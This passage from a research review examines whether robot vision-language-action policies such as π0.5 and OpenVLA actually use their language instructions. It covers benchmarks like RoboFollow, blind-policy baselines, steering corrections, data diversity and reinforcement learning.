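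In Ma and Anand's experiments, reinforcement didn't make up for missing examples. A model that had learned only single operations still couldn't combine them after reinforcement, perhaps because it had almost no successes to learn from. Models that had seen two-step programs became somewhat more reliable at two-step problems but no better at deeper ones. Ma and Anand conclude that the examples a model sees before reinforcement determine how deeply it can compose operations. Yuan and colleagues' results are evidence against this as a general rule, because their model learned to solve deeper compositions from reward on two-function problems alone.

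### How close these tasks are to language

A string function resembles a word in that its name is arbitrary, it contributes the same operation wherever it occurs, and the meaning of an expression depends on how its parts fit together. Success with new compositions is therefore evidence of systematic generalisation, as long as the model can't get the right answer while skipping a function.

But the notation makes composition easier than it is in English. The brackets in func_15(func_16(x)) show which function to apply first, whereas in "put the ball next to the box on the tray", the last three words could describe where the box is or where the ball should go. A function also works the same way in every context, while "large" picks out different sizes for mice and houses. And an agent in a simulated room has to connect words like "red" and "ball" with things it sees, which a model that transforms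 strings never has to do with function names.

Instructions with word limits are closer to everyday use, since many of the requests come from real users. But the generated part mostly concerns the form of the reply, such as the number of sentences in a recipe for tiramisu. A short program can check that number but not whether the recipe would work.

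## Do robot policies follow the instruction or the scene?

Most current robot policies that take instructions, including π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA, are vision-language-action models. Such a model starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the web, and is trained further on recordings of robots to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. OpenVLA outputs movements as tokens. It divides the range of each number in a motor command into 256 steps and represents each step with one of the 256 least-used tokens in its vocabulary. π0 and π0.5 add a smaller network that refines random numbers into a short series of movements.

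Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* that most of this training is imitation. The model learns to reproduce what the robot did in each recording, and the recording's label serves as the instruction. These labels are often as repetitive as BabyAI's templates. In RoboFollow, each training task has 50 recordings but only three wordings, such as "pick up the block", "grasp the block" and the same words in another order. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) notes that robot data is far less varied than the web data the model was trained on earlier, and that training on it weakens the model's existing links between words and objects. Results from these policies are therefore better evidence about the effects of narrow training language than about learning from reward.

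### Success without an instruction

Lian and colleagues trained their blind policy on LIBERO and on 24 tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. One task was to put a can in a drawer and close the drawer. On RoboCasa, the policy that never received an instruction succeeded in 44.6% of trials, and the policy that received instructions succeeded in 47.8%. With 50 trials per task, the standard error of this 3.2-point difference is about two points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

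Their remedy, LangForce, trains a policy so that its actions depend on the instruction. It tries to increase this quantity:

log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v)

The first term is the log-probability of the demonstrated action a given the image v and the instruction ℓ, and the second is its log-probability given the image alone. The difference is 1 bit if the instruction raises the action's probability from 0.4 to 0.8, and 0 if the probability is 0.8 with or without the instruction. LangForce estimates the same quantity from how much easier the instruction is to guess once the action is known.

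LangForce raised success on RoboCasa to 52.6%, but a blind policy does so well on that benchmark that we can't tell whether the gain came from language. A more informative test used a real robot and trained the policies on four vegetables in the same scene. The LangForce policy succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the ordinary policy in 71. But the trials used only those four vegetables, and *APT* notes that LangForce concentrates on familiar tasks.

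### New instructions in familiar scenes

π0.5 was not the only policy that kept doing the original task when Fang and colleagues gave it counterfactual instructions in LIBERO scenes. Some of these instructions named objects that had only been part of the background in training, and others named objects that were new to the scene. The table adds two more policies and shows how often each one touched the named object and the original one.

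| Policy | Touched the named object | Touched the original object | Completed the new task | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT carried out the original task in more than three-quarters of trials, although nobody had asked for it.

Fang and colleagues could partly correct this without retraining the policies. At each step they calculated one movement with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerated the difference:

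a = a_blind + ω(a_reading − a_blind)

Suppose the blind prediction is to move 2 cm to the left and the instruction changes this to 1 cm to the left. With ω = 1.5 the robot moves 0.5 cm to the left, and with ω = 3 it moves 1 cm to the right. With a separately trained blind policy for the first term, this method raised π0.5's success on new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and reduced how often it completed the original task from 60.9% to 36.2% of trials. Exaggerating the instruction's effect can help only if the instruction already shifts the movement in the right direction.

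### RoboFollow's four levels

RoboFollow, which Guo and colleagues published in September 2026, tests only movements that appear in its training data, so a failure is unlikely to come from an unfamiliar movement. It has four sets of tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. They cover spatial relations; colour, size and shape; the route an object takes and the way it faces; and instructions that use "not", "if" and "first … then". The scene alone leaves the task highly uncertain, so the policy has to use the instruction.

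Each set has four levels, which the spatial tasks illustrate:

- L0 repeats the training conditions. One instruction is to pick up the block to the right of the red ball.
- L1 keeps the instruction but moves objects. The red and green balls swap places, so the same words now refer to a different block.
- L2 keeps the layout but combines familiar words in a new way. "The block to the left of the red cylinder" describes a block that the training instructions identify by the red ball.
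- L3 changes both the layout and the instruction.

The intent score measures whether the robot goes for the right object, place, route or branch of an "if" instruction at each stage. The execution score measures whether it completes the physical step. Guo and colleagues trained and tested nine policies. The table gives their intent scores on the spatial tasks and their averages over all four sets and levels.

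| Policy | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.1 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 44.9 | 55.7 |
| ACoT-VLA | 100.0 | 8.7 | 60.9 | 48.0 | 53.5 |
| π0 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 15.7 | 48.4 |
| FAST-WAM | 83.1 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 41.9 | 39.3 |
| Motus | 73.4 | 11.3 | 26.9 | 29.8 | 36.8 |
| LingBot-VLA | 80.9 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 46.4 | 35.2 |
| X-VLA | 76.7 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 45.7 | 34.3 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 71.4 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 36.0 | 32.7 |
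| OpenVLA-OFT | 9.8 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 10.7 |

Six policies scored exactly zero when the objects moved. OpenVLA-OFT's zero means little, because it had barely learned the training tasks, but the other five had learned them well. The training instructions refer to three blocks, so a policy that guessed among them would sometimes have been right. These five must have gone consistently to the wrong place, presumably the one that the instruction had referred to in training.

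Eight of the nine policies scored higher when both the instruction and the layout changed (L3) than when only the layout changed (L1). They may do better with the extra change because they memorise a place for each sentence. They would then follow a familiar sentence to the old place, which is now wrong, but would have some chance of success with a new sentence because they have no memorised place for it.

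π0.5 did best overall, but its average over the four sets fell from 92.1 at L0 to 56.0 at L1, 38.5 at L2 and 36.1 at L3. Poor motor control doesn't explain the drop, since its overall execution score (53.0) was close to its intent score (55.7).

π0.5 didn't ignore its instructions either. With empty instructions, its overall intent score fell from 55.7 to 12.3, and it completed only 6% of tasks under training conditions, close to the 8% ceiling for a blind policy. It therefore needed the sentence to choose a task, but its L2 scores show that it often couldn't use the parts of a sentence in a new arrangement.

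In the route tasks, behaviour could depend closely on the wording of the instruction. A training instruction might be to avoid passing over the red slab, which meant going over the green one. The L2 instruction was to pass over the green slab, so the correct movement was the same. π0.5 completed 81.3% of these tasks with the training instructions and none with the new ones, and no other policy completed more than 2% with the new ones.

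### Remedies that didn't close the gap

Guo and colleagues tried several remedies on the tasks about colour, size and shape. To test scene understanding, they first asked the underlying vision-language models 20 questions, such as the colour of the rightmost cube. PaliGemma, the model on which π0.5 is built, answered one correctly, and the version inside π0.5 answered three after training. Qwen3-VL, a newer model, answered 19. They built a policy on Qwen3-VL and also tried mixing questions about images into the policy's training to preserve its ability to answer them. The table shows intent scores for policies trained only on the colour, size and shape tasks.

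| Policy | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.6 | 75.7 | 37.8 | 45.8 |
| π0.5 with exaggerated effect of the instruction | 43.6 | 37.8 | 28.6 | 24.6 |
| Built on Qwen3-VL | 67.9 | 6.3 | 31.1 | 14.8 |
| The same, with questions about these scenes | 68.2 | 0.0 | 21.8 | 0.0 |
| Built on Qwen3-VL, with LangForce | 65.1 | 6.3 | 18.6 | 0.0 |

A policy built on a model that could describe the scene almost perfectly still didn't act on the description. The comparison with π0.5 doesn't isolate the effect of the vision-language model, because the part that generates movements also differs. LangForce, which uses the same design as the third policy in the table, didn't improve scores at L1 and lowered them at L2 and L3. Guo and colleagues suggest that LangForce strengthens the statistical link between sentences and movements without teaching the policy what the parts of a sentence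 mean.

Exaggerating the effect of the instruction lowered scores at every level, although a similar method had helped on LIBERO. In a LIBERO scene, the policy's blind prediction, made without the instruction, is usually a steady movement towards one habitual task, so subtracting it makes sense. In a scene with 16 tasks, the policy has no such habit. Guo and colleagues argue that its blind prediction is a guess among many movements, and that amplifying the difference between the blind and instructed predictions mostly adds noise.

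Doubling the recordings per task from 25 to 50 helped only a little, raising π0.5's score by about five points at L0 and four at L2. Using five wordings instead of one raised L1 from 72.8 to 79.0 and L3 from 41.5 to 53.0, but L2 hardly changed (31.6 and 32.0). This fits the earlier finding that paraphrases make a policy less sensitive to wording, but they don't show it how to recombine words.

None of these experiments varied the layout in training, apart from shifting objects by a centimetre or two. A policy could therefore succeed in training by memorising a place for each sentence. Guo and colleagues leave training on more varied layouts to future work, so their results don't show that the same policies would fail after it.

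Guo and colleagues also ran a small pilot with π0.5 on a real robot. The robot succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with eight training instructions and in 6 of 40 with eight new ones. All six successes came from "pick up the blue cube" and "pick up the larger blue object", which referred to the same cube if the real objects matched the simulated ones. In at least one trial the robot also reached for the blue cube when told to pick up the red one, so some of the successes may reflect a habit of picking up that cube. The two sets of instructions also covered different tasks, so the pilot is weaker evidence than the simulated tests. RoboFollow uses simple shapes and short tasks, and Guo and colleagues haven't established that its results carry over to more complex real-world work.

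### When the instruction overrides the image

A policy can read its instruction, locate the named object and still reach for the wrong place. *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, from November 2026, compares six policies on LIBERO tasks and records where the gripper first closes. When the scene stayed the same but the instruction named another object, OpenVLA-OFT and two other policies went to the location used in the scene's original task. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the newly named object had stood in its own training scene, though it wasn't there now. The first three policies therefore followed the scene, while the other three followed the instruction, but by going to a location learned in training instead of identifying the object in the image.

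π0.5 seemed to know where the object was. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from the word for it to its new position rose from 0% to 30%, while in π0 the attention didn't follow. Attention alone doesn't show what guides the arm. The researchers therefore blocked the two routes from instruction to action one at a time, the one through the image and the direct one, in 200 episodes with a moved object:

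- With both routes open, the arm reached the moved object 29 times.
- With the route through the image blocked, it never did.
- With the direct route blocked, it did so 64 times.

The route through the image therefore guides the arm to the right object, while the direct route often leads it back to the old place. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached its target in 199 of 200 episodes even with the direct route blocked, so nothing in training favored one route over the other.

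The researchers used this result to correct the movement v that the policy predicts at each step:

v_new = v + 5v_g − v_d

Here v_g is the change in v due to the route through the image, and v_d is the change due to the direct route. On one set of tasks with moved objects, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. On the original LIBERO tasks, it fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. Fang and colleagues' method, which exaggerates both routes at once, sometimes hurt performance. With it, π0.5 reached a moved can of soup in 5 of 50 episodes instead of 21, and usually closed its gripper on the butter that was now in the can's old place.

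The correction can't supply knowledge that the policy lacks. It didn't help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, for which π0.5's attention showed little preference when the instruction named it. A policy that handles new instructions better also doesn't necessarily handle moved objects better. The policy from *APT* reached the named object more often than π0.5 when the instruction changed (50.1% against 44.6%), but less often when the object moved (54.9% against 62.6%).

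### More varied demonstrations

If policies ignore instructions because each scene has one usual task, adding other tasks to the same scenes should help. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, did this without recording new demonstrations:

1. A vision-language model examines a moment in an existing recording and suggests another instruction that the robot could have followed from there, along with a simple command. For a robot driving straight on, these might be "turn right at the orange table" and "turn right".
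2. A smaller policy, trained only on simple commands, generates the movement.
3. The new instruction and movement become an alternative ending to the recording.

The same image now goes with several instructions and movements, so a policy can't predict the movement from the image alone. In 27 navigation tasks in offices, a kitchen and a park, this training improved success by 27% over training without the alternative endings. This is presumably a difference in percentage points, because Glossop and colleagues also say that success roughly doubled. A robot arm trained the same way also succeeded about twice as often when the table held distracting objects. Without distractors, the image revealed the task, and the two kinds of training gave similar results.

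Human judges found only about 70% of the added alternative instructions accurate. The others were often wrong because the movement would have led to a collision. Despite these errors, adding the contrasting instructions apparently helped.

A few real demonstrations of other tasks can also weaken a policy's habit of doing a scene's usual task. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each scene's usual task and varied the number of demonstrations for four other tasks. With no demonstrations of those four tasks, it succeeded at them in 3 of 40 trials. With one demonstration of each it succeeded in 8, and with two of each in 22. Adding their method for exaggerating the instruction raised these figures to 8, 20 and 30. Once the training included demonstrations of the four tasks, however, they were no longer new to the policy.

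The strongest evidence for variety on a larger scale comes from *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), from Physical Intelligence, the company that also developed π0 and π0.5. The researchers trained a policy on recordings from many robots, videos of people, web data and failed attempts. Its prompts state how fast and how well the robot did each task, so that the policy can learn from poor attempts without imitating them by default. Some prompts also include an image of what the scene should look like next.

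In four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, π0.7 followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than π0.5. It also did better with unusual descriptions, such as "the object I would use to eat soup". Ai and colleagues also tested instructions that contradicted the training data. The recordings always showed rubbish going into a bin and dishes into a tub, and the robot was told to do the reverse. π0.7 did this far more successfully than its predecessors. To move food from the microwave to the fridge, also the reverse of the recordings, it needed generated images of the next step. A separate model trained on web data produced those images, so part of the success came from that model's ability to interpret the instruction.

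π0.7 differs from π0.5 in so many ways that a comparison between them can't show what caused the improvement. A more controlled experiment removed the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks. Performance on new short tasks fell substantially, but hardly changed when the researchers removed a random fifth instead. Variety therefore mattered in its own right, as it did for the smaller agents that learned "not" from more nouns.

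π0.7 often succeeded at more than 90% of familiar tasks but at 60% to 80% of unfamiliar ones. Ai and colleagues say they have so much training data that they often can't be sure whether a task is really new. RoboFollow's designers can be sure, because they control the training instructions, but its nine policies don't include π0.7.

### Training by reinforcement

Few studies have tested whether reward helps robot policies with new instructions. Liu and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning for OpenVLA, a robot policy, on a simulated task of moving an object from a table into a container. They first gave the policy 140 demonstrations, then let it practise and rewarded it for completing stages of the task. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, worked better than two methods commonly used for language models. Practice took about 42 hours on one graphics processor.

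The policies had trained with 16 objects and 16 tables. Liu and colleagues then tested them on three kinds of change:

- Changes to execution included new starting positions and objects that moved partway through the task. Reinforcement brought large gains over imitation.
- Changes to meaning included new objects, new containers, new wordings and a choice between two objects. The gains were moderate.
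- Changes to appearance included new tables and textures. Reinforcement and imitation did about equally well.

A policy that practises encounters its own mistakes and can learn to recover from them, while demonstrations mostly show successful movements. This explains the gains in execution and may explain some of the gains in meaning. A robot that tries again after a failed grasp will succeed more often with an unfamiliar object, even if it understands the instruction no better. An intent score like RoboFollow's would separate better understanding from better execution.

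*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from these gains and looks for a more efficient mixture of demonstrations and practice, since practice takes far more resources than imitation.

The training tasks also gave the policy little incentive to use the instruction. Liu and colleagues treat a choice between two objects as a new kind of test, which suggests that the table normally held only one object to pick up during training. A policy that ignored the object's name would then have earned the same reward. Reinforcement learning might improve language use more in scenes that offer many tasks and change their layout between episodes, because the policy could no longer earn reward by memorising where to go.
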